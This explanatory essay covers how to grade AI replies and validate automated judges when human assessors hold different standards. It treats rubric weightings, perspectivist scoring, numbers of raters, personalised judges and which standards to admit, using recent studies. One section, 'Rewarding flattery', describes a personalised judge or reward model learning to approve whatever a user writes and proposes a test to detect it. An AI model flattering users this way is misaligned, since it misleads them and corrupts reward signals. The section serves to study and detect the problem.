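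The researchers also tried a set of weightings in which safety could weigh up to 0.55. If safety is the one criterion that opposes the majority, the difference can then fall to 1 − 2 × 0.55 = −0.10, and the comparison becomes undecided again. This happened to 238 of the 756. Choosing between the two sets is a value judgment that the team makes before grading starts. The team can measure how often each set agrees with people's preferences, but it might still want to protect safety in cases where most raters would sacrifice it for other criteria.

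Stakeholders who can't put numbers on their values could compare a few pairs of replies instead. For each of the 80 MultiPref raters, the researchers took up to four of her earlier choices between replies where the criteria conflicted, and worked out which weightings would have produced those choices. For two raters, no weighting fitted. Among 4,847 later judgments, the inferred weights settled 110 that the stricter rule had left open. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of those, and the weights gave the opposite answer in 16. A team could try this with Carla, but these figures suggest that it would gain few grades and that about one in seven of them would be wrong.

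Weights also can't express every standard, because they always let enough of one quality make up for a lack of another. One assessor may treat a threat as a veto, so that it makes a reply disrespectful however honest the reply is. Another may rank the qualities in strict order and consider honesty only when two replies treat the father equally well. A rubric has to state such rules separately.

### Which criteria graders apply alike

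Even when every criterion has a weight, a rubric can leave scoring choices to whoever runs it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a toolkit that makes many of these choices explicit. Normally, the toolkit adds up the weights of the criteria a response meets, subtracts any penalties, and divides by the total of the positive weights. Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1. A response meets the first and fails the last, and the judge can't assess the one weighted 2. If the team leaves that criterion out, the response scores 3/4 (75 percent). If the team counts it as zero, the response scores 3/6 (50 percent). With a pass mark of 60 percent, the response passes only if the criterion is left out.

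Rao and Callison-Burch also provide some evidence on which criteria judges apply in the same way. They had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, check AI-written research reports against 931 criteria that AI researchers had written for 65 questions. The models disagreed on 27.9 percent of judgments about critical analysis, but only 14 to 15 percent of those about listing items or going into depth. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from an earlier study by Emirtekin and Özarslan. Human and model graders of students' short answers agreed more on factual and definitional criteria than on those that needed inference or a sense of context. Both results suggest that agreement falls as criteria require more judgment, though neither measures how often people agree with each other on value-laden criteria.

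Assessors sometimes disagree more about thresholds than about direction. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. On a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy, it matched the label 87 percent of the time. On graded scales for satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity, it matched exactly in only 38 to 58 percent of cases, but came within one step in 85 to 93 percent. The lower exact match doesn't prove that helpfulness is harder to judge, because a scale offers more ways to miss than a yes-or-no question. But the near misses show why a rubric should describe what separates a 3 from a 4 if the team wants people with different thresholds to enter the same number.

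Benchmarks can make criteria look more settled than they are. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell if a response meets a single criterion, such as a formatting or content requirement in the user's request. Four models labelled each case, and two more examined those on which the four kept disagreeing. If those two also disagreed, the researchers dropped the case. That is reasonable for testing a judge's accuracy, but it removes the cases where a criterion may have two defensible readings. Even in a sample of the remaining cases, two human graders' labels matched the benchmark's only 85 percent of the time.

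### Human-written and generated rubrics

Many teams have a model write their rubrics because writing them takes time. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones on 1,147 pairs of responses, keeping the judge and procedure the same. They measured how often the judge's verdict matched the recorded human preference. GPT-5.1 matched 54.6 percent of preferences with its own rubrics and 82.9 percent with human-written ones. Across the seven judges compared, human rubrics added between 22 and 28 percentage points, and generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly didn't eliminate the difference.

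Some of the failures reflect different ideas of a good answer. One user asked for code that converts every possible SQL database query to the format used by MongoDB, another database. The human rubric required a response to admit that covering all cases is unrealistic and to define a limited scope. The generated rubric required particular software libraries and complete coverage. It therefore scored a response that appeared to attempt everything above the one the human rubric favoured for admitting its limits.

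The difference was largest for safety. With one method, Gemini 3 Flash matched 25.3 percent of human preferences on safety pairs using its own rubrics and 91.3 percent using human ones, which spelled out when a response should refuse. Random guessing would match about half, so the lower score suggests that the generated rubrics often applied something close to the opposite standard, for instance by rewarding a helpful answer where people wanted a refusal. Selection may exaggerate the effect, because Zhang and colleagues kept pairs likely to mislead judges, such as when the worse response was longer or better formatted.

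The human rubrics may not capture the right standard either. Two people drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on and removed those that seemed subjective. The gap therefore measures how far models depart from the criteria these people shared. Zhang and colleagues call a generated criterion a "hallucination" if it matches nothing in the human rubric, and 54 to 76 percent of generated criteria were hallucinations, depending on the method. Many were irrelevant or needlessly strict, but a criterion that only one drafter cared about would also count as a hallucination. Ana's main criterion for respectfulness could be one of these.

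Judges still filled gaps in good human-written rubrics. One request was for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback, and the rubric made both the real quarterback and the screenplay format essential. One response was a screenplay about an invented player. The other was about a real player but was neither a screenplay nor set in the NFL. The judge noted that both responses failed on the quarterback, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. In another case, both responses met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie by considering healthy habits, which the rubric didn't mention.

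### Do finer criteria remove the dependence on standards?

The team could break "respectful" down into criteria that anyone can check. Ana and Ben may never agree on whether the reply honours the father, but they both see that it doesn't advise an apology. If all of R's criteria are like this, the team can easily fix the labels for each one. The remaining dispute is whether failing to advise an apology should count against a reply, and how heavily.

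A written rubric removes part of a label's dependence on the assessor, and the weighting test shows how much. The test also works for single replies if the rubric sets a pass mark. The rubric then supports a grade when every permitted weighting puts the reply on the same side of that mark. Suppose Ben's standard and Ana's original one are two weightings of R's criteria, R permits both and anything in between, and all ten graders score the criteria alike. R then supports a grade on exactly the 70 replies where the two standards agree. It leaves the other 30 undecided, and "undecided by R" is itself a fixed label that both groups can confirm. If the team narrows R to Ben's weights, all 100 replies get a grade, but 30 of those grades depend on the choice of his weights.

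The choice of criteria is harder to neutralise than the choice of weights. Nobody can test a grade against unwritten criteria, and small changes in wording can change scores substantially. For example, Zhu and Lazar's rewriting of the MoReBench criteria raised average scores by 18 points. Checkable criteria can also miss what people care about, so a sneering reply can pass because it advises an apology. Zhang and colleagues concede that their yes-or-no checklists favour what a judge can verify over nuance, and may be poorly suited to highly subjective tasks such as creative writing.

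Finer criteria let others see the value judgment and challenge it, which Röttger and colleagues count among the main benefits of prescriptive guidelines. To keep that benefit, the team should store the version of R, each criterion score and who gave it, the permitted weights, and any trade-off the team added to reach a grade. If Carla trusts the graders' scores on checkable criteria, she can apply her own weights and recompute all 100 grades without reading a reply. If she cares about something R leaves out, such as whether the reply mentions the father's health, someone has to go back to the text and score that.

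## Scoring a model against one label, a distribution or each assessor

The team's ten graders can't read every reply a deployed model sends, so the team now wants an automated judge to grade the replies. It tests candidate judges on the 100 replies that the graders have already labelled. Suppose for now that no grader makes a mistake, so the graders agree on 70 replies and split six to four on the other 30, with Ben's group, the majority, calling them "respectful". Which judge looks best depends on how the team turns these 1,000 labels into a score.

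### Three scores

Most teams merge the labels first. If *m*ᵢ is the majority label for reply *i* and *g*ᵢ is the judge's grade, then

accuracy against the merged label = share of replies on which *g*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ.

A team can keep the proportions instead. If *p*ᵢ is the share of graders who call reply *i* respectful and *q*ᵢ is the share that the judge predicts, then

distance from the distribution = average of |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| over all replies.

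Lower is better here, and a judge that gives a plain verdict counts as predicting a share of 1 or 0. The team can also score the judge separately for each person. If *y*ᵢₐ is the grade that assessor *a* gives reply *i*, and *g*ᵢₐ is the judge's grade when it grades on her behalf, then

accuracy for assessor *a* = share of replies on which *g*ᵢₐ = *y*ᵢₐ.

| Judge | Merged label | Distance | Ben's group | Ana's group | Average over graders |
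|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows Ben's standard | 100% | 0.12 | 100% | 70% | 88% |
| Always follows Ana's original standard | 70% | 0.18 | 70% | 100% | 82% |
| Predicts the exact split, then gives the likelier grade | 100% | 0 | 100% | 70% | 88% |
| Follows the standard of whoever is assessing | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(For the last judge, the first two scores come from merging or counting the ten grades it gives each reply.)

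A team that reports only accuracy against the merged label would call the first judge flawless, although four of its ten graders would reject 30 of the judge's 100 grades. The other scores reflect this disagreement. When a judge gives one plain verdict per reply, they contain the same information, because the distance on each reply is the share of graders who disagree with the verdict, so the distance of 0.12 and the agreement of 88 percent add up to one.

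There are several ways to measure distance, and they can rank judges differently. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two grades is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Suppose one judge predicts that 80 percent of graders will call each contested reply respectful, and another predicts 40 percent. The true figure is 60, so both are off by 20 points. But the divergence is 0.105 for the first judge and only 0.081 for the second, even though the second gets the majority wrong. If both judges gave the grade they considered more likely, the first would match all 100 merged labels and the second only 70. The divergence is larger when a judge underestimates a minority than when it overestimates one by the same amount, and it is infinite when a judge gives zero probability to a grade somebody gave. A team should decide whether it wants these penalties before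 it compares judges.

### Why one answer per reply can't beat 88 percent

A model that gives every grader the same answer can't average above 88 percent over the graders, however good it is. Its answer can match all ten graders on each of the 70 uncontested replies, but at most six on each of the 30 contested ones, which six graders labeled "respectful" and four labeled "not respectful". The model can therefore match at most 70 × 10 + 30 × 6 = 880 of the 1,000 labels.

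For any pool of assessors, the ceiling is the average, across replies, of the largest share of assessors who give the same grade. A judge reaches it by always giving the most common grade. The ceiling depends on which assessors the team includes. If the team added two more who hold Ana's original standard, the contested replies would split six to six and the ceiling would fall to 85 percent.

Reaching the 88 percent ceiling may not be the best policy. In this pool, only a judge that follows Ben's standard throughout reaches it, and Ana's group agrees with that judge just 70 percent of the time. If the judge followed Ben's standard on 15 contested replies and Ana's on the other 15, every grader would agree with it 85 percent of the time. Agreement from Ana's group would rise by 15 points, while the average would fall by only three. But the judge would apply neither standard consistently, so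 nobody could explain its grades by pointing to one.

### What a perfect distribution leaves out

The third judge in the table predicts every split exactly, but Ana's group still rejects 30 of its grades. The judge has learned how many people give each grade but not which people. Ten graders can split six to four in 210 ways, depending on who is in the six, and the predicted distribution is the same for all of them.

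Suppose a second pool of ten graders also splits six to four on each of the 30 replies, but a different six say "respectful" each time, and every grader says it 18 times in total. A judge that predicts 60 percent on each reply has a distance of zero from both pools. In the first pool, you can infer a grader's other 29 answers from her answer on one reply, but in the second you might be able to infer very little. A team that stored only the proportions couldn't tell which pool it had.

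A judge that predicts the distribution perfectly can still give worse grades if it draws its verdicts at random from that distribution. Suppose it picks "respectful" 60 percent of the time on contested replies. Its verdicts will have the right proportions over many draws, but each matches a random grader with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so average agreement across graders falls to 85.6 percent. Predicted proportions are useful for warning users that people disagree or for estimating how many will object, but they are not enough to grade a reply by a particular person's own standard.

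### Weak and strong perspectivism

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021), an early statement of perspectivism, distinguished a weak version from a strong one. Under weak perspectivism, a team gathers many views of each item but may still reduce them to one label, by a weighted vote or by having experts discuss the item until they can summarise their positions. Under strong perspectivism, the team keeps all the labels when training and testing its models. Khurana and colleagues use "strong" more narrowly, for work in which the model's output also reflects several perspectives.

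A team that practises weak perspectivism will normally score against the merged label. Strong perspectivism allows scoring against either the distribution of labels or each assessor's own label, and the training method can determine which of these scores the model does well on. The simplest method that Basile and colleagues describe is to copy each item into the training data once for every label it received. Each contested reply would then appear six times as "respectful" and four times as "not respectful". Unless the copies also identify the grader, the model can learn the 60–40 split but not that Ana is among the four.

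Basile and colleagues suggest choosing between the versions by placing the task on a spectrum from subjective to objective, using agreement between graders as a guide. They point out that agreement can be low even in medicine, with a kappa of about 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer. Their example also shows why agreement alone is a poor guide. Pathologists who disagree about a slide may all be trying to detect the same feature of the tumour, so merging their labels could bring the team closer to the truth. But Ana and Ben could have the same kappa even if there were nothing further for them to detect.

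Evaluators increasingly use more than one score. The 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a shared task in which research teams submit systems for the same datasets, scored systems on predicting both the distribution of labels and each annotator's labels. Using both scores would identify a system that predicts how annotators split but not which annotator chose which label.

Scoring predictions covers only some of the seven criteria that Khurana and colleagues propose for models that deal with subjective input. A model should recognise when an input allows several valid answers, whether because of ambiguity or differing perspectives, and why. It should predict people's judgments accurately, reflect how common each opinion is and represent minority views. It should also convey all this without making the output tedious to use. For the daughter's question, the last two criteria conflict,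 because a reply that set out every view of filial duty would represent everyone but might help her very little.

They then checked which criteria 64 papers had tested. Most focused on predicting judgments. None explicitly tested whether a model could tell ambiguity from a difference in perspective, and none examined how to present several views to a user. One tested whether a model could identify why an input was open to interpretation. The counts are only indicative, since the search wasn't exhaustive and only one author coded each paper, after the group had compared notes on about a tenth of them.

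Some of the metrics they list are also narrow. One correlates the spread of a model's predictions with the spread of the labels, which tests only whether the model is more uncertain on items where people disagree more. A model that predicts 40 percent "respectful" for a reply is exactly as uncertain as one that predicts 60 percent, so a model could get a perfect correlation and still predict the wrong majority label on every item.

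### Validating a judge without a gold label

So far, each grader has had one grade in mind for each reply, but some graders would accept either grade. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), a later version of their paper on judges without gold labels, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues study what happens when such a grader has to pick one. They still collect human ratings, but they let each person tick every label that could reasonably apply.

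Suppose ten people grade a reply by ticking every label they find reasonable. Six tick only "respectful", two tick only "not respectful", and two tick both, so eight people support "respectful" and four support "not respectful". If the form had allowed only one answer, the split could have been anything from 8–2 to 6–4, depending on which label the two who ticked both chose. A team that blocks replies when at least 30 percent of graders find "not respectful" reasonable would block this one, but would have let it through if the one-answer form had produced an 8–2 split.

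Guerdan and colleagues represent each reply by these shares, here (0.8, 0.4), and score a judge by its squared distance from them. A judge with shares of (0.9, 0.2) has an error of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. They prove that nobody can recover the shares from one-answer forms alone unless the instructions specify what to do when several labels seem right. The simplest fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell people to use it in exactly those cases.

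Their experiments used 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They measured how much a team loses by picking the judge that agrees best with people's single answers and then using it to filter outputs or estimate how common a property is. In the published version, with nine judges, the chosen judge performed up to 31 percent worse than one chosen with the tick-all-that-apply method. In an August 2025 version with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxic comments by agreement with single answers, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Scored against the fuller ratings, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30 percent less consistent with people's.

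This happened because judges differed in how they chose when they would have accepted either of two labels. When some judges rated a summary "not fluent", they would also have accepted "fluent" about 10 percent of the time, while for others the figure was 53 percent. Two judges can therefore find the same labels reasonable and still give different answers when asked for only one.

The evidence about people is weaker because the existing datasets contained only their single answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second label. They tried a range of values based on what they had measured in the judges. The 31 percent figure is therefore a worst case that partly depends on this assumption. The practical advice needs less evidence to support it. A team with an existing dataset can have people grade about 100 items in both formats and use those grades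 to estimate the missing information, which in the experiments worked almost as well as knowing it.

The method deals with people who are undecided between labels. Ana and Ben would each tick only one box on every contested reply, so the shares would stay at 0.6 and 0.4. But the method makes the choice of a threshold for action more visible, because the team has to set one. If it blocks replies that at least 30 percent of graders consider disrespectful, it blocks all 30 contested replies. If it requires half, it blocks none of them. Guerdan and colleagues leave this decision to whoever uses the judge, because someone filtering content for children may want a lower threshold than someone measuring how often a model is rude. The threshold determines what to do with a reply, so an assessor can accept the threshold and still think that the reply deserves the opposite grade.

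### How many graders a reply needs

Suppose the team draws graders at random from a large population in which 60 percent hold Ben's standard and 40 percent hold Ana's original one. The table gives the chance that the majority label on a contested reply follows Ana's original standard. It also gives the standard error of the estimated share who hold Ben's standard, which is roughly how far the estimate typically lies from 60 percent.

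| Graders per reply | Majority follows the less common standard | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 28 points |
| 5 | 32% | 22 points |
| 11 | 25% | 15 points |
| 101 | about 2% | 5 points |

With the usual three or five graders, about a third of the merged labels on contested replies would follow the minority's standard only because of who happened to grade them. With eleven graders, a quarter still would. The estimated shares are too rough to distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one.

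In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) describe a larger study of this problem at Google. They built a simulator from real datasets with many ratings, including 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity by 17,280 people and 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety by 123 people. The simulator compares two models that differ in quality and checks whether a benchmark would detect the difference at the 5 percent significance level. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500.

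One to five raters per item was often too few, and reliable results that reflected the variety of opinion often needed more than ten. On a fixed budget, adding items helped more than adding raters when the score was accuracy against the majority label, but adding raters helped more when the score used the whole range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough with the right balance of items and raters, while a larger budget with the wrong balance could still give unreliable conclusions.

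This is consistent with the table. Merged labels on contested replies remain unreliable with any affordable number of graders, but a comparison of two models averages over many replies, so adding replies makes the comparison more reliable without improving the label on any particular reply. The simulator starts with two models that differ on the chosen score, so it tests how reliably a benchmark detects that difference. It doesn't test whether the team chose the right score.

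Scoring a judge against each assessor also requires several labels from each person, which the trade-off between items and raters doesn't account for. The team could buy 1,000 labels on 100 replies by having ten people grade every reply or by having 1,000 people grade one reply each. Both plans provide ten labels per reply, and the larger crowd is a better sample of the population, but the team learns almost nothing about anyone's standard from a single label.

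### Stable rankings

Developers often care less about individual grades than about which model scores best, and they want that result to hold when the graders change. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) tests this by ranking the models using all the graders, ranking them again using random subsets of graders, and checking how similar the rankings are.

They propose a scoring method that is meant to make rankings steadier. It fits the same kind of model as Dawid–Skene, with one true quality level per item. But instead of settling on the likeliest level, it gives each response partial credit:

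credit = P(incorrect) × 0 + P(partly correct) × 0.5 + P(correct) × 1.

A response that is probably correct but might be only partly correct gets slightly less than 1 credit. A model's score is the average credit of its responses.

The method helped most where graders disagreed a lot. In MT-Bench, 65 people judged 960 responses from six models, and graders were unanimous on only 16.6 percent of the responses. The standard deviation of a model's rank across subsets averaged 0.259 under majority voting, 0.223 under Dawid–Skene and 0.197 under the new method. The improvement is small, and with all the graders included, majority voting and the new method ranked the six models in the same order. On two other datasets the rankings never changed under any method, which is unsurprising because each dataset compared only two systems. On a small medical dataset with 39 summaries and two graders, the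 new method was less stable than majority voting (0.587 against 0.503).

A method can also achieve stability more easily if it consistently favors one group's labels. In the running example, the new method would treat Ana's group as unreliable, as Dawid–Skene does, and label the 30 contested replies respectful with near certainty. This would remove almost all the partial credit that should reflect disagreement. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models can obscure genuine minority perspectives when the models' assumptions don't fit.

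This can change which model wins. Suppose 90 percent of model X's replies are respectful by Ben's standard but only 60 percent by Ana's original one, while model Y scores 85 and 80 percent. Merged labels follow Ben's standard, so X wins by 90 to 85. Averaged over the ten graders, X scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 and Y scores 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 80 = 83. The first ranking might be very stable, but a team that checked only its stability would not learn that counting the same labels differently reverses it.

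### Estimating one assessor's standard

To exceed the ceiling, a judge must give different assessors different grades, so it needs information about each assessor. This can be her past grades, values she has stated or demographic facts about her. A personalised judge uses this information to predict her grade, and a personalised reward model uses it to predict which replies she will prefer. Developers can use the reward model to steer a language model towards those replies.

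Past grades are the most direct evidence. Suppose Carla comes from a population with the same 60–40 split, and everyone slips on 5 percent of replies. She grades one contested reply "not respectful". The probability that she holds Ana's original standard is then

0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.93.

A second contested reply with the same grade would raise it above 0.99. The team doesn't need to know the standards in advance. Basile and colleagues describe work on hate speech that grouped graders by how similar their labels were, and the groups gave clues to the graders' social backgrounds.

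Stated values cost less to collect. Carla could write that she puts honesty before a parent's feelings, and the judge could apply this to replies unlike any she has graded. But her statement leaves out how much hurt she would accept for a given gain in honesty, and people don't always grade by the principles they state. The judge also has to score each reply on honesty as Carla would, and in the MultiPref experiment other people's scores were a poor substitute for a rater's own.

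Demographic information is often the easiest information to get about an assessor. In persona prompting, a developer uses it to tell a language model what kind of person to answer as, such as a retired teacher from Manila. Khurana and colleagues think modelling an individual requires enough of her own labels as well as demographic information.

Whatever the judge uses, the team should test it on unseen grades from the same person. According to Khurana and colleagues, some researchers instead have another language model compare personalised replies with ordinary ones, and report how often the personalised replies win. Such judges can favour longer replies, replies in a certain position or their own output, so a personalised system could win often without suiting Carla any better.

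The target for this test is below 100 percent. If Ana slips on 5 percent of replies, a judge that applied her standard perfectly would match 95 percent of her labels, which is still more than Ana would match if she graded the same replies again. The labels also have to be recent. Ignoring slips, a judge that grades exactly as Ana does today would match 70 percent of the labels she entered a year ago, so a team that tested it on those labels would reject the judge that best matches her current standard.

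### Too few grades

Most users will never grade 100 replies for a developer. Suppose each new user grades five picked at random and makes no mistakes, and the judge assumes Ben's standard whenever none of the five is contested. There is a 16 percent chance of that. When it happens, the judge grades every reply correctly for a user who holds Ben's standard, but gets all 30 contested replies wrong for a user who holds Ana's original standard. The second user's expected accuracy is therefore 0.84 × 100 + 0.16 × 70, or about 95 percent. The average over all users would be 98 percent, but all of the errors would fall on the minority who hold Ana's original standard.

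Well-chosen questions solve the problem in this pool because one contested reply is enough to tell the standards apart, but real standards vary in more ways. If people could differ independently on ten yes-or-no questions of value, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible standards, and a grade that depended on one of those questions would rule out only half of them. The team can then ask first about the replies that divide its existing graders most evenly, and fill in the remaining grades from graders who gave similar answers. If two grades are still possible, the judge should show both or ask Carla, since a default would again favour the most common standard.

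More grades are also needed when people are inconsistent. If graders contradict themselves a quarter of the time, about 15 percent of their labels are slips. Carla's first "not respectful" would then raise the probability that she holds Ana's original standard to only about 0.80, rather than 0.93.

### Demographic shortcuts

A judge with little other information about users may rely on their demographic groups, which can improve its score while treating some people badly. Suppose half of the users are older and half are younger. Sixty percent of the older users and 30 percent of the younger ones hold Ana's original standard, and everyone else holds Ben's. A judge that ignores age should follow Ben's standard, which matches 55 percent of users, for an average accuracy of 70 + 30 × 0.55 = 86.5 percent. A judge that applies each age group's majority standard matches 65 percent of users and averages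 89.5 percent.

Despite a three-point gain that looks like successful personalisation, the judge now grades every contested reply wrongly for the 40 percent of older users who hold Ben's standard. It would have graded all of those replies correctly for them if it had ignored their age. The judge has treated a fact about the group as a fact about each member. Khurana and colleagues likewise caution that a differing perspective may belong to an individual and need not come from any demographic group.

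The remedy is to let a person's own grades override the group's. Suppose an older user calls one contested reply respectful. With a slip rate of 5 percent, the probability that she holds Ana's original standard falls from 60 percent to

0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 7 percent.

One informative grade therefore outweighs everything the judge inferred from her age. Scores broken down by group help to find groups for which a judge performs badly, and Khurana and colleagues mention an index that measures how much a model's performance varies between groups. But in this example, the judge's accuracy for older users as a whole rises from 82 to 88 percent when it starts stereotyping them, so the team has to look at individual users to see which users it became less accurate for.

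### Rewarding flattery

Suppose Carla drafts a message to her father and asks the judge whether it is respectful, hoping to hear yes. If the team trains the judge on how pleased she is with its answers, it may learn to approve of whatever she writes. The risk is greater with a personalised reward model, because developers train the language model to produce what the reward model scores highly. A lenient reward model can therefore teach the language model to praise messages that a lenient judge would only misgrade.

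Measuring accuracy for each assessor may not reveal that a judge flatters them. Carla may grade her own messages more leniently than other people's. If the test labels include her grades of her own messages, a judge that flatters her will match them better than one that applies her usual standard, and the team will conclude that it has learned how she judges. Khurana and colleagues raise the underlying question of whether what a user wants is always what she needs.

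The team can check by having the judge grade the same 50 messages twice for Carla, once as the work of strangers and once as her own. If the judge approves 30 the first time and 42 the second, changing the author altered at least 12 grades. Unless Carla thinks authorship matters to whether a message is respectful, those changes don't follow from her standard. The team should then estimate her standard only from messages in which she has no stake, and apply it to her own. The team should also keep fixed labels for anything that doesn't depend on her values, such as whether a reply gets the time of the ceremony right, so that her approval can't make up for a factual mistake.

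## Whose standards count

A judge that can learn Carla's standard can also learn the standard of a user who thinks an ethnic slur is a respectful way to refer to his neighbours. A team that lets labels depend on the assessor therefore has to decide which standards its judge will follow. Fixed labels also require a choice, because the team has to decide whose standard to impose on everyone else. In the pool of ten, majority voting imposes Ben's standard on Ana's group, even if nobody on the team meant to take a side.

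*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* describes options ranging from "democratic" to "expert-driven". Every member's view matters when a community sets its own norms, but people with no medical training can't reasonably label medical data. The paper counts lived experience as a form of expertise and points out that a model's decisions don't affect everyone equally. Suppose eight hearing graders find a reply about deafness inoffensive and two deaf graders find it offensive. The reply would be labeled inoffensive under a democratic rule, but offensive if the deaf graders were treated as the experts. The ten grades are the same in both cases, so the team can't use them to choose between the rules.

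### Grounds for leaving a standard out

Excluding graders can make a benchmark look better. If the team dropped Ana's group, the other six graders would agree on all 100 replies, and the highest possible score for a judge that gives everyone the same answer would rise from 88 to 100 percent. The team therefore shouldn't exclude graders for disagreeing with the others. It needs grounds that it could state before seeing any grades.

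Setting aside an assessor's grade is easiest to defend when the grade rests on a factual error. Suppose Hugo marks a reply as politically biased because it says that burglaries fell last year, and he believes they rose. If reliable figures show a fall, the team can show them to Hugo and ask him to grade again. If he now calls the reply unbiased, the team should drop his first grade and keep his standard, since his mistake was about the facts. But he might say that the reply is still biased because it mentions burglaries and leaves out fraud. That is a view about what a fair answer should include, and the team can't refute it with the figures.

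A grader may also misread the task. Someone who calls the reply to the daughter disrespectful because it contains a spelling mistake has judged its spelling, not whether it is respectful. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* gives the example of a painting of a bird, which people might reasonably label "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". However, a team can mistake a reasonable response for a misreading. The paper cites an experiment by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the rule than that it had the features the rule prohibited. They may have understood the question but been reluctant to get someone into trouble.

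The law can forbid acting on an assessor's standard, but that doesn't show the standard is mistaken. Suppose a letting agency uses a model to answer enquiries, and the law forbids the agency to turn tenants away because they have children. Irene grades a reply that turns a family away for this reason as "fair" because she thinks owners may choose their tenants. The agency can't let the model follow her standard. But laws can be unjust, and the same reply might be legal in a neighbouring country, so the law doesn't settle whether the reply is fair. The team should keep Irene's grade as a record of her view and leave it out of the labels that determine what the model sends.

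The last ground for excluding a standard is harm to people outside the exchange. A pupil asks for a funny post about a classmate's stammer and thinks the result is harmless. A judge that follows the pupil's standard will agree, although the classmate has had no say. That is a good reason not to use the pupil's standard. But this ground can exclude too much, because people also disagree about harm. Ana could have argued that the advice to skip the ceremony harms the father, who is also outside the conversation, which would rule out Ben's standard. To use this ground, the team has to decide for all assessors what counts as harm and how much is too much. So even a team that indexes its labels to assessors needs at least one fixed standard for deciding which others to admit.

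### "Correct for him"

Suppose the team accepts every assessor's standard. Greg thinks that members of a certain ethnic group deserve no courtesy, and he grades a reply that calls them vermin "respectful". Critics of indexing labels to assessors object that his grade would then be correct for him.

This objection is strongest against grader-indexed labels. On both versions of contextualism, Greg's label is correct because it fits the standard he held when he entered it, though a contextualist can still condemn that standard.

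According to assessment relativism, Ana, Ben and the rest of the team can call Greg's label wrong, because they assess it by their own standards and it is wrong by those standards. There is no neutral position from which Greg's grade is as good as theirs. Greg would assess the label differently, but that gives them no reason to call it correct.

Objectivists answer that this does not account for the authority of moral claims. When Ana tells Greg he is wrong, she means that he ought to respect these people whatever he values. If truth depends on the assessor, Greg can call her grade wrong in the same sense, and she can appeal only to a standard that he rejects.

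The relativist can reply that Ana's standard requires respect from everyone, including people who reject it, so by her standard Greg's values don't excuse him. An objectivist who argues with Greg also has to rely on premises he rejects. The two sides disagree about whether Ana's standard can be better than Greg's independently of anyone's standard. Objectivists think moral criticism has no real authority unless some standards are better in this way. Relativists think people can sincerely condemn a bigot even if none are.

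The team can decide what its judge will do without resolving this. It can refuse to build a judge that follows Greg's standard because of what that judge would do to the people he despises, and an objectivist and a relativist can both refuse for that reason.

### When people think only one answer can be right

Objectivists often claim that ordinary people treat moral claims as true or false for everyone. Wright cites the psychologists Goodwin and Darley in support, but they found that this depends heavily on the issue. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Goodwin and Darley's 2008 study, only 17 percent of participants gave an objectivist answer about the wrongness of euthanasia, compared with 83 percent for robbery. Goodwin and Darley later found that people gave more objectivist answers when they believed that most others agreed about an issue.

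One explanation is that people take widespread agreement as a sign that there is a fact to agree on. Moss and colleagues propose another, that people call a moral question relative to signal that they tolerate disagreement about it, and objective to signal that they don't. They tested parts of this idea in five experiments with Americans recruited online.

In the first two studies, participants read someone's answer to the question of whether two people who disagree about a moral issue can both be correct. The objectivist had said that at most one can be correct, and the relativist that each can be correct by their own moral standards. Participants considered the relativist more tolerant and empathic, of better moral character, and better company, whether they rated one of these people (210 participants) or both (200 participants). Those who rated both also thought the objectivist took morality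 more seriously.

In the third experiment, 440 participants each rated 16 fictional people, who either shared or opposed the participant's view on one of 44 specific issues. Participants thought relativists had better characters than objectivists when the person opposed their view, and worse characters when the person shared it. Racial discrimination was one of the three issues where sharing the participant's view helped the objectivist most. Moss and colleagues warn against reading much into results for single issues, but this one is relevant to Greg because it suggests that people think less of someone who condemns racial discrimination and then adds that those who disagree can be correct by their own standards.

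In the fourth experiment, 352 people first gave their honest answer about one of 12 issues. They then answered as if to impress someone who agreed with them, and again as if to impress someone who disagreed. They gave more relativist answers for the person who disagreed. Asked what would matter more for making a good impression, 67 percent chose appearing tolerant over appearing committed to their values if the other person disagreed, but only 21 percent did if the other person agreed.

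These results show that people know which answer will please whom, but they don't show that this knowledge influences what people say. The fifth experiment tested for that influence by telling some of its 1,094 participants that a future participant who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate their answers. This made no detectable difference. Moss and colleagues suspect that an anonymous stranger's opinion was too weak an incentive. That is plausible, but the main prediction of their theory still lacks direct support.

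The experiments also didn't test assessment relativism. "Each can be correct by their own standards" is closer to nonindexical contextualism, since an assessment relativist thinks any one assessor can count only one of two conflicting claims as correct. Participants may also have misunderstood the statements. In a follow-up, the fictional people said explicitly that their view covered all moral issues, but 42 percent of participants still thought at least one of them meant only some issues.

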